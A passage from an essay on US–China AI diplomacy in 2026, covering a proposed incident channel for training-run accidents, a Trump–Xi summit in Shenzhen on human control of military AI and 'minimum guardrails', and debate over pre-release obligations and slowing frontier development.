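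An incident channel could reduce one danger of unequal deterrence, which is that a government mistakes an accident for sabotage. If a Chinese training run failed and Beijing suspected the United States, Washington could deny involvement at once and perhaps supply evidence. But the leader might have to reveal more than the laggard, since its more advanced models would probably have the newest kinds of accident. Neither government would learn through the channel that the other had started a recursion that was going well.

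Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

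None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the Dialogue. On November 24, Gilad Abiri still described the next round in Caixin as scheduled for that month. By early December it was therefore unclear whether the promised exchange had taken place, or whether the two governments counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange.

Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes that the two countries discuss slowing down. Washington has shown little sign that it is ready for this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he wouldn't allow strong regulations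 to suppress the technology. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead, which rules out a common ceiling for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
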